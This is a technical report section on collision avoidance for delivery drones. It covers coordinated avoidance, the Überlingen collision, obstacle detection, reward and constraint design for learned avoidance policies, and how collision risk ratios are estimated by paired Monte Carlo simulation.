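Drones that approach each other slowly can get very close before a time-based alarm sounds. TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, estimates the time to the closest point of approach by dividing distance by closing speed, according to a booklet in the online library SKYbrary. For two drones 10 m apart that close at 0.2 m/s, the estimate is 50 s. An alarm set to 10 s would not sound until they were 2 m apart. TCAS therefore also alerts at a fixed distance, and a drone needs a similar limit.

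### Why two drones can dodge into each other

Two drones can be more likely to collide if both try to avoid each other than if only one does. Suppose two drones approach each other on parallel tracks 1 m apart. They touch if their centres come within 1.2 m, so they will collide if neither changes course. Each has time to move 2 m sideways, but a tracking error may send it to the wrong side.

| Drone A | Drone B | Distance as they pass | Result |
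|---|---|---|---|
| Moves away | Flies straight | 3 m | Safe |
| Moves towards B's track | Flies straight | 1 m | Collision |
| Moves away | Moves away | 5 m | Safe |
| Moves away | Moves towards A's track | 1 m | Collision |
| Moves towards B's track | Moves towards A's track | 3 m, on swapped sides | Safe |

Let p be the probability that a drone picks the wrong side. If only drone A manoeuvres, the two drones collide with probability p. If both manoeuvre and choose sides independently, they collide when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This is higher than p whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.2, for example, the collision probability rises from 20% to 32% when both drones manoeuvre.

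Simulations of crewed aircraft show the same effect. Riedel reports that two TCAS-equipped aircraft that do not coordinate have a higher collision risk than a pair in which only one has TCAS. He adds that induced collisions are a significant part of those that remain in simulations of aircraft with DAA systems.

Testing a policy only against intruders that fly straight gives no evidence of how it handles an intruder that is also trying to avoid it. Callari and colleagues assume that the intruder is unaware of the drone, and their drone chooses one manoeuvre and never revises it. That is reasonable for their encounters with crewed aircraft, but if two such drones chose the same side, neither could correct the mistake.

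In reciprocal avoidance, two drones share the manoeuvre needed to avoid a collision. Let u be the smallest change in their relative velocity that prevents the collision. One drone changes its velocity by u/2 and the other by −u/2, so their relative velocity changes by u. Both have to use the same method and agree on which side to pass. If the other object is a gull that doesn't react, the relative velocity changes by only u/2. A policy trained entirely against copies of itself could learn to make only half the manoeuvre, so its training and test encounters should include drones and birds that do nothing to avoid it.

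Drones can agree on which side to pass without communicating if they share the rule that aircraft meeting head-on should both turn right. In the example above, the drones then pass 3 m apart regardless of which has the worse tracking error, provided both recognise the encounter as head-on. But if B's track were 4 m to A's right, the drones would pass safely without turning, and turning right would bring them together. The rule therefore needs a clear limit on which encounters count as head-on.

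### How crewed aircraft coordinate

TCAS solves the problem by exchanging messages. When the system on one aircraft selects a descent, it sends the other aircraft's system an instruction not to pass below. Riedel explains that if both systems choose at the same time, the one on the aircraft with the lower ICAO registration address can override the other. With more than two aircraft, each pair coordinates separately.

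Small drones usually cannot take part in this exchange. ASTM F3442 and DO-396 assume that the crewed pilot will not see the drone and that only the drone will therefore manoeuvre. Riedel points out that bright strobe lights could undermine this assumption, because a pilot who sees the drone may also turn. For encounters between two small drones, DO-396 suggests ways to communicate but gives no concrete guidance on using them.

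Messages between aircraft are not enough if somebody else can give a conflicting instruction. On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, and the two systems had correctly chosen opposite directions. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
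|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

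The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller was alone and moving between two workstations, and he did not hear the Boeing's crew report their descent. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the traffic was on their right, but it was approaching from their left.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) identifies two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. It also describes the international rules and the operators' procedures for TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, while the Boeing operator's manual gave priority to TCAS.

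Riedel classifies Überlingen as an induced collision because the Boeing would have stayed level without the TCAS instruction to descend. TCAS can reverse an instruction when the other aircraft does the opposite of its coordinated instruction. Its designers later corrected this reversal logic in version 7.1, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory assessed in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009).

A delivery drone can face the same kind of conflict. A traffic-management service may issue a command to descend while the avoidance policy commands a climb, and the remote pilot may send a third command. The operator must decide before the flight which command takes priority, and the other drone's operator needs a compatible rule.

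### Buildings, trees, cranes and wires

Fixed obstacles are easier to predict, although crane arms swing, branches sway and power lines sag in hot weather. Detecting these obstacles is harder than predicting how they will move.

Callari and colleagues confine each avoidance manoeuvre to a tube around the planned path, a few tens of metres across, so that a swerve doesn't take the drone into a known obstacle or another drone's route. A crane that went up after the last survey may stand inside that tube. The expected number of such obstacles on a route is

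N = λ × A × T

where λ is the number of new obstacles per square kilometre per month, A is the area covered by the tube and T is the age of the map in months. Suppose that 0.05 new cranes or masts appear per square kilometre per month, the tube is 60 m wide and the route is 10 km long. With a three-month-old map, N is 0.09, or about one unmapped obstacle for every 11 routes. With a week-old map, it is about one for every 145.

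Official records may also leave out obstacles at the drone's height. In the United States, builders away from airports generally have to notify the FAA only of structures taller than 200 ft (61 m), which is just above the example drone's cruising height of 60 m.

Thin objects are hard to detect even at short range. If the example drone's camera has an 89° field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, each pixel near the centre covers about 9 cm at 30 m. At that distance, a mast 30 cm thick covers three pixels, but a power line 2 cm thick covers only a fifth of one and does not fill a pixel until it is 6.5 m away.

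Software can often detect a thinner wire because the wire crosses many pixels, but it may fail when the wire hangs in front of trees. If the drone detected the wire only when it was 6.5 m away, it would have to fly at about 5.5 m/s or slower to stop outside its 1.6 m margin.

Two cameras mounted side by side also have difficulty measuring the distance to a horizontal wire, because they rely on matching points between their two images and every point along the wire looks alike. A LiDAR can miss the wire too, since beams 0.2° apart are about 10 cm apart at 30 m and the wire can pass between them. A cautious design treats the space between two power poles as blocked even when the sensor has not detected a wire there.

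### When the drone misidentifies an object

Many designs classify each tracked object and use its class to set the margin and predict its motion. Motion alone is a poor guide to the class, because a hovering drone or kestrel moves no more than a mast does. Radar can often distinguish spinning propellers from flapping wings, but it cannot use wingbeats to identify a gull that is gliding.

Apparent size can also be misleading, because a gull with a 1.4 m wingspan at 30 m looks as wide to a camera as a helicopter with an 11 m rotor at about 236 m. Cameras measure distance poorly, so the software may confuse the two until it has tracked the object for some time.

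| Object | Mistaken for | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering drone | Mast | The policy passes close by, and the other drone moves into its path |
| Gull | Drone | The policy expects a steady course or a coordinated turn |
| Distant helicopter | Nearby gull | The policy reacts too late to stay well clear |
| Mast | Hovering drone | The policy makes an unnecessarily wide detour |

The last mistake wastes some battery charge, while the others can cause a collision. A safe design therefore assumes the more dangerous class when it is unsure. If mistaking a drone for a mast costs C on average and a needless detour costs c, the policy should treat the object as a drone whenever the probability that it is one exceeds

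c / (C + c)

If C is 1,000 times c, the threshold is about 0.1%. The software would have to put the probability that the object is a mast at about 99.9% or higher before it used the smaller margin.

For an unidentified object, the policy should assume no cooperation and combine the widest margin and the sharpest turn among the classes that remain possible, because no single class is worst in every respect. A helicopter needs the widest margin, for example, but a bird may turn less predictably. Treating every lamp post this way would make it hard to fly down a street, so the software also needs ways to rule classes out. It can treat a match with a mapped mast as good evidence that an object is fixed, but it shouldn't rely on a few seconds without movement, because a delivery drone may hover for longer.

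A classification that changes from frame to frame can make the drone swerve back and forth. The software should keep the more dangerous class until there is enough evidence against it. Software tuned to discard birds, as F3442's definition of a false alert encourages, may also discard a distant helicopter.

### Data for encounter models

Engineers build encounter models for crewed aircraft from long-term radar recordings. They search the recorded tracks for encounters, extract variables such as speed and height, and fit a probabilistic model that preserves the relationships between them. Katz and colleagues note, for example, that aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. They list models for aircraft that fly without instructions from air traffic control, including helicopter air ambulances, small uncrewed aircraft and hobbyists' drones, but warn that there may be too little data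 on new types of aircraft.

Researchers can now collect data on drones from Remote ID broadcasts. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* studies drone traffic and collision risk at several urban locations in the United States. According to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, the researchers found that drones made by DJI dominate the recorded flights. Remote ID data omit drones that don't broadcast. Delivery drones may also fly quite differently from the camera drones that make up much of DJI's range. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) recommends more data collection and a more effective Remote ID system.

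Tracks of two drones trying to avoid each other are harder to obtain, because such encounters are rare and their outcome depends on the software in both aircraft. Engineers can generate these tracks by simulating the policy against itself, against other manufacturers' systems and against drones that do not react.

Bird radars provide many tracks, and an FAA technical note found that such a radar consistently detected more birds than human observers did. These tracks may still be incomplete, however. For the Leeuwarden recordings, Mossaberi and colleagues chose the weeks with the least rain, an antenna blocked the radar in one direction, and in other directions the radar detected only the higher birds. An encounter model built from these recordings would underrepresent wet weather and low-flying birds, and the example drone always flies low.

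Ground-radar tracks also do not show how birds would have reacted to a drone. The wildlife surveys record reactions, but mostly as categories such as "looking" or "flying away", and a simulation needs positions and velocities. Operators could get these by saving the tracks of the drone and the bird from every encounter in service. They would also have to estimate how many birds the sensor missed, or the model would contain only the birds easiest to detect.

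To model fixed obstacles, engineers need to know how often new ones appear and how far away the drone's sensor can detect them. *Shielded UAS Operations* (Askelson and Haritos, 2024) reports on FAA-funded research into detect and avoid for flights that stay close to structures. Detection distance depends on the sensor, so an operator still has to measure it by flying towards known wires and masts in different light and against different backgrounds.

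## Designing and training the avoidance policy

Before training starts, an engineer chooses what information the policy receives, what it can command and what it is rewarded for. These choices largely determine how hard the policy will be to assure, and changing one of them later requires retraining and retesting it.

### Depth images or tracked objects

A policy can work directly from sensor data or from a list of objects supplied by a tracker. *Vision-based Distributed Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses sensor data. Its network compresses the last three depth images from a forward-facing camera, which together show motion, into 50 numbers. It needs no tracker and no radio contact with other drones.

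The risk is that the network responds to features of the image that have nothing to do with danger. Zhuang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Policy Learning for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance with Causal Feature Selection*, trained Huang's design with eight simulated drones in an open playground, where the drones had only each other to avoid. Adding drone-shaped obstacles barely affected the policy, but adding cubes sharply reduced its success. The scenery mattered too. These are the shares of simulated drones that reached their goals without a collision:

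| Scene | Original design | Modified design |
|---|---|---|
| Playground, as in training | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| Forest | 69.1% | 86.8% |
| Forest with four cylinders | 50.6% | 76.5% |

More than half of the network's internal representation did not help it choose an action, and the modified design switches those parts off. This improved performance considerably, but almost a quarter of the drones still failed in the hardest scene.

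*Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (Ourari, Cui and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that uses tracked objects instead of depth images. In two dimensions, the policy needs only ten numbers: the drone's own position and velocity, the distance and direction of its goal, and the distance, direction and velocity of the nearest other drone. It learned to avoid collisions in 30 minutes on two desktop computers. An engineer can systematically test combinations of ten numbers, but not of the thousands of pixels in a depth image.

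A policy that receives only a short list of objects cannot avoid a bird that the tracker has missed. The small drones in Ourari's real flights could not detect each other, so they broadcast their positions by radio. Listing only the nearest object is also dangerous near structures. A policy avoiding a gull would receive no information about a construction crane behind the gull until the crane was the nearer object.

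The example drone probably needs both a list of tracked birds and aircraft and a coarse set of distances to walls and trees, which are hard to describe as single objects. A few distances can be enough in simple surroundings. The policy in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) avoided a single fixed obstacle in all of its real flights, but three sensors would leave wide gaps through which a gull could approach.

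### From rotor thrusts to fixed manoeuvres

The policy's commands can be anything from the thrust of each rotor to a choice among a few prepared manoeuvres:

| Command | What the policy has to learn | Effect on assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Rotor thrusts | Balance, flight and avoidance | A bad command can tip the drone over |
| Accelerations | The flight path and how sharply to turn | Engineers can cap commands at what the tilt limit allows |
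| Velocities | Direction and speed | A conventional controller keeps the drone stable, but may lag behind abrupt commands |
| Fixed manoeuvres | Which manoeuvre to use, and when | Engineers can fly each one in advance, but none may suit the encounter |

Limits on the drone's commands apply whatever the network outputs, so an engineer can rely on them without understanding the network. Huang and colleagues restricted forward speed to between 0 and 2 m/s, which prevents the drone from flying backwards, where its camera cannot detect anything.

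The Amazon policy that Callari and colleagues tested is one of the simpler designs, since it chooses only a direction. The flight controller moves the drone to the edge of the permitted space, keeps its forward speed constant, and starts returning it to the route 20 seconds after the manoeuvre began. An engineer could fly the real drone in every direction the policy can choose and measure how far it moves.

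A fixed set of manoeuvres has to match the hazard. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists the manoeuvres of ACAS sXu, which include climbs and descents at 500 ft/min (2.5 m/s) and turns of 3° per second. At 15 m/s, such a turn accelerates the example drone sideways at only 0.8 m/s², a seventh of its acceleration at maximum tilt. In the 0.6 seconds of usable time before a head-on gull arrives, the turn would move the drone 14 cm sideways. These manoeuvres suit avoiding aircraft that the drone detects from much further away.

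### What the reward pays for

Huang and colleagues use a typical reward function. The drone receives a reward for every metre it gets closer to its goal and a bonus when it arrives. It receives a fixed penalty for a collision and a smaller penalty for coming too close to anything. The smaller penalty grows as the gap shrinks, so the drone doesn't have to crash to learn about danger.

These penalties discourage dangerous flying but do not rule it out. Ourari and colleagues penalized each drone whenever another was within 7 m, although they counted a collision only below 1.5 m. When five simulated drones swapped places across a circle, the smallest gap averaged 12.4 m. With 50 drones it was 1.67 m, well within the penalized range.

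How large must a penalty be? The Crazyflie drone in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* has to reach a target and hover there, and its published task reward has this form:

reward per step = 20S + 0.5(10 − d) + 10C − penalties for jerky flight and slow convergence

S = (1 − tanh(d / 0.2)) × (1 − tanh(|v| / 0.3))

Here d is the distance to the target in metres and v is the drone's velocity in m/s. S is near 1 only when the drone is almost at the target and almost still. C is a similar score that also accounts for tilt and rotation. A drone hovering exactly on target receives a reward of 20 + 5 + 10 = 35 per step, and there are 100 steps per second. Training discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward one second away counts for 37% of its value.

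Suppose the drone can reach its target in one second by squeezing past an obstacle, or in two seconds by a safe route. It earns about 4 per step on the way and 35 per step from then on. With discounting, a successful shortcut is worth about 1,535 and the safe route 815. A drone that crashes halfway along the shortcut has earned only 158, and also pays a penalty K, discounted to 0.605K. The shortcut therefore gives the higher expected reward whenever the probability of a crash is below

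719 / (1,377 + 0.605K)

| Crash penalty K | The shortcut pays if the crash probability is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% |

A penalty of 100 hardly changes the result when the reward is 35 per step. Very large penalties can make training unstable, as the Crazyflie researchers found when they raised theirs while training with a standard algorithm.

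The discount rate also affects safety. At 1% per step, a collision five seconds ahead counts for less than 1% of its full penalty, so training gives the policy almost no incentive to act early.

Avoidance conflicts more with a drone's task when the task requires flying close to obstacles. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) describes avoidance and racing as conflicting aims, because a racing drone has to fly fast through gates that are themselves obstacles. A drone inspecting a power line has a similar problem, since it has to approach the wires that are its main hazard.

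### How ACAS X calculates its policy

ACAS X is a useful comparison because regulators have accepted it and its policy also comes from optimization. Its designers face the same trade-off between safety and usability. According to a speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a system that alerted pilots all the time would in theory be perfectly safe, but pilots could not work with it.

The designers begin with a Markov decision process that has few variables. Katz and colleagues list five for the version that issues climbs and descents: the height difference, the climb rate of each aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The time variable replaces the entire horizontal geometry, which keeps the number of states manageable.

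The computer starts at the moment when horizontal separation runs out, when each state either is or is not a collision. It then moves back one time step. For every state and possible instruction, it calculates the probability of each next state, assuming the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after an uncertain delay. It averages the penalties for those next states and adds the penalty for the instruction.

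Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 10 for an instruction to climb. If climbing now leaves a 20% chance of collision, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 1,000 + 10 = 210. If doing nothing leaves a 90% chance, its expected penalty is 900. The computer stores both numbers and uses the lower one, 210, as the penalty for this state when it moves back another step. Once it has worked back far enough, the table contains an expected penalty for every instruction in every state.

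In flight, the system does not know the exact state, because its sensors make errors. The tracker therefore supplies several possible states with a probability for each, and the system averages their costs. In this made-up example, the intruder will pass either above or below:

| Instruction | Cost if it passes above | Cost if it passes below | Average if "above" is 70% likely | Average if "above" is 80% likely |
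|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 900 | 50 | 645 | 730 |
| Descend | 50 | 900 | 305 | 220 |
| Wait | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

At 70% the system waits for better information, and at 80% it descends. Katz and colleagues describe the same behaviour in an illustrative ACAS X policy when the two aircraft are at nearly the same height. The calculation assumes that the uncertainty will disappear after the next action, so the system never manoeuvres just to get a better measurement.

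The policy also gives no instruction when none can prevent the collision, because an instruction would only add a penalty. A learned policy that is penalised for each manoeuvre may likewise take no action when it is too late to avoid a gull.

*Demonstrating ViSafe* warns that small drones in dense traffic need a finer choice of manoeuvres, which could make the table too large to be practical. Its system instead solves an optimization problem during flight.

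### Several hazards at once

A table that covered every combination of two or three intruders would be enormous. ACAS X looks up each intruder separately, notes the worst cost of each action, and chooses the action whose worst cost is lowest. Applied to a gull and another drone, again with made-up costs, the method works like this:

| Action | Cost for the gull | Cost for the other drone | Worst cost |
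|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 20 | 700 | 700 |
| Turn right | 600 | 30 | 600 |
| Climb | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Continue | 800 | 100 | 800 |

The drone climbs, although climbing is not the best response to either hazard alone. However, the separate costs can be too low, because each is calculated as if the drone will have only that hazard to deal with afterwards. If two intruders are equally close on opposite sides, turning either way can look equally bad, and the system may choose no manoeuvre.

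A learned policy can avoid this approximation, but only if its training encounters include several hazards together. With the table, though, an engineer can look up every cost and find out why the drone climbed, whereas a neural network's output comes with no such explanation.

### Why ACAS sXu puts aircraft before obstacles

An operator can supply ACAS sXu with a map of terrain and obstacles. EUROCONTROL states that when avoiding an aircraft conflicts with avoiding an obstacle, the system prioritizes avoiding the aircraft. On crewed aircraft, by contrast, a terrain warning cancels any collision avoidance instruction and blocks new ones until ten seconds after the warning ends.

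The guide doesn't explain the difference, but it probably reflects who would be hurt. An airliner that hits a hill kills everyone on board. A small drone carries nobody, so hitting a mast usually damages only the drone, while hitting a helicopter could kill the people in it.

That reasoning does not apply to a bird and a wall. Under the earlier suburban assumption, half of all gull strikes bring the example drone down. Suppose that every collision with a wall does. If flying straight on has a 60% chance of hitting the gull and swerving has a 40% chance of hitting the wall, the drone has a 30% chance of falling if it flies on and a 40% chance if it swerves. A rule that always put avoiding airborne objects ahead of avoiding fixed ones would make the drone swerve, which is the more dangerous option. If the gull were a helicopter, swerving would be right even if the drone were certain to hit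 the wall.

Many learned policies have no order of priority among the things they avoid. Zhuang and colleagues, for example, use the same collision penalty for drones and obstacles. To train a policy to put avoiding a helicopter ahead of avoiding a wall, an engineer has to set different penalties and give the policy input that distinguishes the two, which a depth image alone may not do.

A different approach is to rule out manoeuvres that lead towards an obstacle. *Learning-to-Fly* (2020) points out that ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, can steer a drone close to a fixed obstacle while avoiding another drone. The paper's method confines every manoeuvre to a tube of airspace chosen in advance, as Amazon's method does.

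### Policies published in 2025 and 2026

Early learned policies often imitated an expert program that had perfect knowledge of the simulated world. Most recent ones use reinforcement learning, commonly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The hazards in their training vary considerably.

Some policies train only on fixed obstacles. The one in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, which also has a safety filter, averaged 7 m/s over more than 35 m in a real flight. It did poorly among dense moving obstacles, partly because its training included none. The policy in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* crossed real courses of poles reliably but had more trouble with plants and stacked blocks. It makes 13.3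 decisions per second, so the example drone would travel 1.1 m between decisions.

Other researchers add moving obstacles. In *Flying in Highly Dynamic Environments with End-to-end Learning Approach* (2025), the drone trained among fixed obstacles and five moving ones, up to 1 m in size, that crossed the arena at 1–6 m/s. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) describes simulated tests in a corridor with up to 25 fixed obstacles and up to 25 moving ones, which flew back and forth in straight lines at 1–5 m/s. The researchers also flew their drone among pedestrians, including some who appeared suddenly from behind cover.

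The fastest real encounters were in *OmniRisk*, which used thrown objects at relative speeds of up to 15 m/s and ran 50 trials for each object in each location. A gull flying head-on at the example drone would approach twice as fast and, unlike a thrown ball, could turn.

Policies for avoiding other drones mostly come from separate research. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) trains two different fleets to keep apart and reports about 140 hours of training in total. Two learned policies earned more reward together than a learned policy paired with a rule-based one. This result suggests that a policy's performance depends on what the other operator has installed, but it does not give a collision rate. *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms* (2025) includes both other drones and obstacles that fly towards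 the drones at random, but its simulated world is a flat square.

Nobody appears to have published a policy trained on birds, other drones and fixed obstacles together. The moving obstacles in these simulations typically fly straight, wander at random or head for the drone, and they do not flee or turn together as birds do. A policy trained only among drones performed much worse around cubes, so an engineer cannot assume that one trained to avoid balls and boxes will also avoid gulls.

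### Constrained training

The shortcut calculation showed how hard it is to choose the right crash penalty. In constrained training, the engineer sets a limit on danger instead, and the algorithm looks for the highest reward within that limit. The November 2026 Crazyflie policy, for example, was trained this way among fixed obstacles, obstacles that moved at random and obstacles that flew towards it. Training ran 8,192 simulations in parallel for a total of about 790 million steps, or 91 days of simulated flight.

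The researchers wanted the drone to stay at least 0.1 m from every obstacle and from the edge of the arena throughout at least 95% of ten-second flights. A flight either passes or fails this test, which gives the algorithm little to learn from, so they counted unsafe steps instead. If the average number of unsafe steps per flight is at most 0.05, then at most 5% of flights can contain one. This limit is usually stricter than the original. If each violation lasts 20 steps, for instance, at most 0.25% of flights can contain one.

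After each batch of simulated flights, the algorithm computes the change PPO would make to the network. If that change satisfies an estimate of the limit, the algorithm applies it. Otherwise, it applies the nearest change that does. If no change satisfies the estimate, it applies one that reduces the violations.

This kept the Crazyflie policy's violations low with little loss of task reward. Penalties can also work. When the researchers trained a humanoid robot to squat, PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as the constrained method, but the right penalty varied greatly between tasks. In hardware tests, the Crazyflie avoided the obstacles, including two that approached it, and stayed inside the arena, but the paper doesn't give the number of flights or a success rate.

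A low violation rate in training is not a guarantee. The paper proves that the method stays close to the limit if each update uses enough simulated flights, but the researchers acknowledge that their experiments used too few. For their network, which has more than 131,000 adjustable weights, the proof would require about 470 million flights per update, even under mild assumptions about the errors.

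Discounting weakens the guarantee further, because violations late in a flight hardly count. With the published discount and 1,000 steps per flight, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 115 on the probability of a violation, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The researchers say that the policy is much safer in practice than their guarantees imply. That may well be true, but the evidence for it comes from the simulated flights, not the proof.

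Even a limit that held exactly would apply only to the simulated obstacles, and it might be too loose. A 5% violation rate in ten-second flights amounts to 18 violations per hour in an arena full of obstacles. A delivery drone meets hazards far less often, so the rate per encounter matters more. In the suburban example, the drone must not hit a gull in more than 1% of encounters. A policy that entered its safety margin in 5% of encounters would meet that requirement only if at most one in five of those violations ended in a collision.

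## Measuring collision risk in simulation

Engineers estimate how often a trained policy collides per encounter by freezing it and flying it through thousands of randomly drawn simulated encounters. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, estimates a probability by repeating a random trial many times. A computer can simulate more encounters with gulls overnight than a delivery drone would have in years, but the estimate depends on which encounters the engineers draw and what they count.

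### Running every encounter twice

For a learned policy, the paired simulations that Riedel describes would follow these steps:

1. Draw an encounter from an encounter model, including the starting positions, the intruder's movements, the wind and the sensor errors.
2. Simulate it with the policy switched off, so that the drone keeps to its planned route.
3. Simulate the same encounter with the policy switched on.
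4. Record the smallest separation in each run and whether the drone manoeuvred.
5. Repeat with a new encounter.

Both runs should last until the drone is back on its route. A simulation that stopped as soon as a gull had passed would not record the drone swerving into a wall a second later.

Suppose the example drone meets other small drones in 10,000 encounters, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) means entering the 50 by 15 ft cylinder from DO-396. The results might be:

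| | NMAC with the policy | No NMAC with the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NMAC without the policy** | 120 (unresolved) | 880 (prevented) | 1,000 |
| **No NMAC without the policy** | 30 (induced) | 8,970 | 9,000 |
| **Total** | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The risk ratio is 150/1,000, or 0.15, made up of 0.12 unresolved and 0.03 induced.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, applied this method to TCAS. They simulated 500,000 encounters under each combination of equipment and pilot behaviour. These are the risk ratios when both aircraft had version 7.1:

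| Pilots | Unresolved | Induced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores TCAS | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

Induced near mid-air collisions (NMACs) were a fifth of the total when both pilots followed TCAS and almost half when one ignored it. The totals alone would not show how much of the extra risk came from manoeuvres that TCAS had ordered.

The paired runs also show how often the policy manoeuvres needlessly. If 9,000 encounters would have been harmless without a manoeuvre and the policy manoeuvred in 1,800 of them, its needless manoeuvre rate is 20%. The risk ratio does not measure this, so a policy that swerves away from everything can still have a good ratio. As a rule of thumb, ASTM suggests keeping false alarms below 10% of the tracks encountered, but it counts a false alarm in the risk ratios only if the alarm leads to a hazardous manoeuvre.

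A collision avoidance system can issue fewer alerts without allowing more collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites results for a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. Over 293,101 encounters, the prototype issued 121,267 alerts, compared with 252,656 for TCAS. On separate sets of encounters, it also had fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than TCAS.

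Those tests used separate sets because a set made for one purpose may not suit another. Engineers fill a safety set with close passes to produce enough NMACs to count, but they need wider passes to measure needless manoeuvres. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) similarly warns that encounters meant to prompt collision avoidance may be unsuitable for testing whether a system stays well clear.

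### Building encounters from recorded tracks

Engineers can use published encounter models for crewed aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) based one on nine months of American radar data. According to Espindle and colleagues, the data cover 24 million flight hours and include 393,077 encounters.

These models are Bayesian networks, which link variables by arrows and give each variable a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. Suppose 60% of recorded aircraft fly low, and 10% of the low ones are fast, compared with 50% of the high ones. Then 26% of all aircraft are fast, and 6% are both low and fast. If an engineer ignored the link and drew height and speed independently, 15.6% of the simulated aircraft (60% of 26%) would be low and fast, and the drone would meet 2.6 times as many of them as it should.

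Katz and colleagues explain that an encounter model often has an initial network, which supplies the starting state, and a transition network, which updates it step by step. *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) compares models whose starting state consists of region, airspace class, height, speed, acceleration, climb rate and turn rate. Their transition networks draw a new acceleration, climb rate and turn rate every second, so the aircraft can manoeuvre at any time.

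If air traffic control is likely to have intervened, engineers have to sample both aircraft's tracks together, because one controller's instructions affect both paths. Otherwise, they can sample two tracks independently and combine them. Independent tracks are reasonable for a gull that ignores the drone, but if the gull flees or attacks, the simulator has to calculate its movements as the encounter unfolds.

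The models are coarse at the height where the example drone flies. Underhill and Weinert recommend including the layer from 50 to 500 ft in tests for F3442, but the models treat every height within it as equally likely. They therefore cannot show whether helicopters are more common at 60 m (about 200 ft) or near the top of the layer. The number of encounters per flight hour also has to come from another source.

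ASTM F3442 requires a "statistically significant number" of encounters, realistic enough for the airspace class, height and region to satisfy the aviation authority. ASTM adds that the set should cover different kinds of crewed traffic:

- For intruders with ADS-B Out, it should include both aircraft that use transponder code 1200, which American pilots use when flying visually without an assigned code, and aircraft with an individual code from air traffic control.
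- For other intruders, it should include aircraft without a transponder and aircraft that have a transponder but no ADS-B.

Aircraft without transponders are hard to record, so engineers usually have to represent them with tracks of aircraft that have transponders. Underhill and Weinert support this substitution for single-engine aeroplanes, because a model built from radar tracks and one built from ADS-B broadcasts produced very similar flight paths. They are less confident about multi-engine aeroplanes.

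F3442 does not define a representative set of birds or small drones. *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) builds on earlier work that derived small-drone flight models from open-source data. Such data can show where a drone is likely to fly, for instance along a power line, but not how its software will react to another drone. An applicant would have to build a bird model from radar tracks and persuade the authority that the model includes enough low-flying birds.

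### How precise the ratio is

A different random draw of 10,000 encounters would give a slightly different ratio. Suppose first that an engineer uses one set of N encounters with the policy, which produces a NMACs, and a separate set of N without it, which produces b. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96s) to the ratio multiplied by e^(1.96s), where

s = √(1/a + 1/b − 2/N)

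With a = 150, b = 1,000 and N = 10,000, s is 0.086. The interval around 0.15 is therefore about 0.13 to 0.18.

Paired runs use the same encounters with and without the policy, so part of the random variation cancels out. If u is the number of unresolved NMACs, the formula becomes

s = √(1/a + 1/b − 2u/(ab))

With 120 unresolved NMACs, s falls to 0.078 and the interval narrows to about 0.129 to 0.175. The gain is small because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 150 NMACs with the policy. Applying the same formula to Amazon's published counts gives an interval of about 2.5% to 4.8% around its risk ratio of 3.5%.

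Pairing helps much more when comparing two similar policies. Suppose the old version has 150 NMACs in 10,000 encounters and the new version has 130 in the same encounters. Treating the two sets of runs as independent gives a 95% interval of −13 to 53 for the number of NMACs avoided, so the new version might be worse. But if the paired runs show that the new version prevented 22 of the old NMACs and caused two new ones, the interval is 10 to 30.

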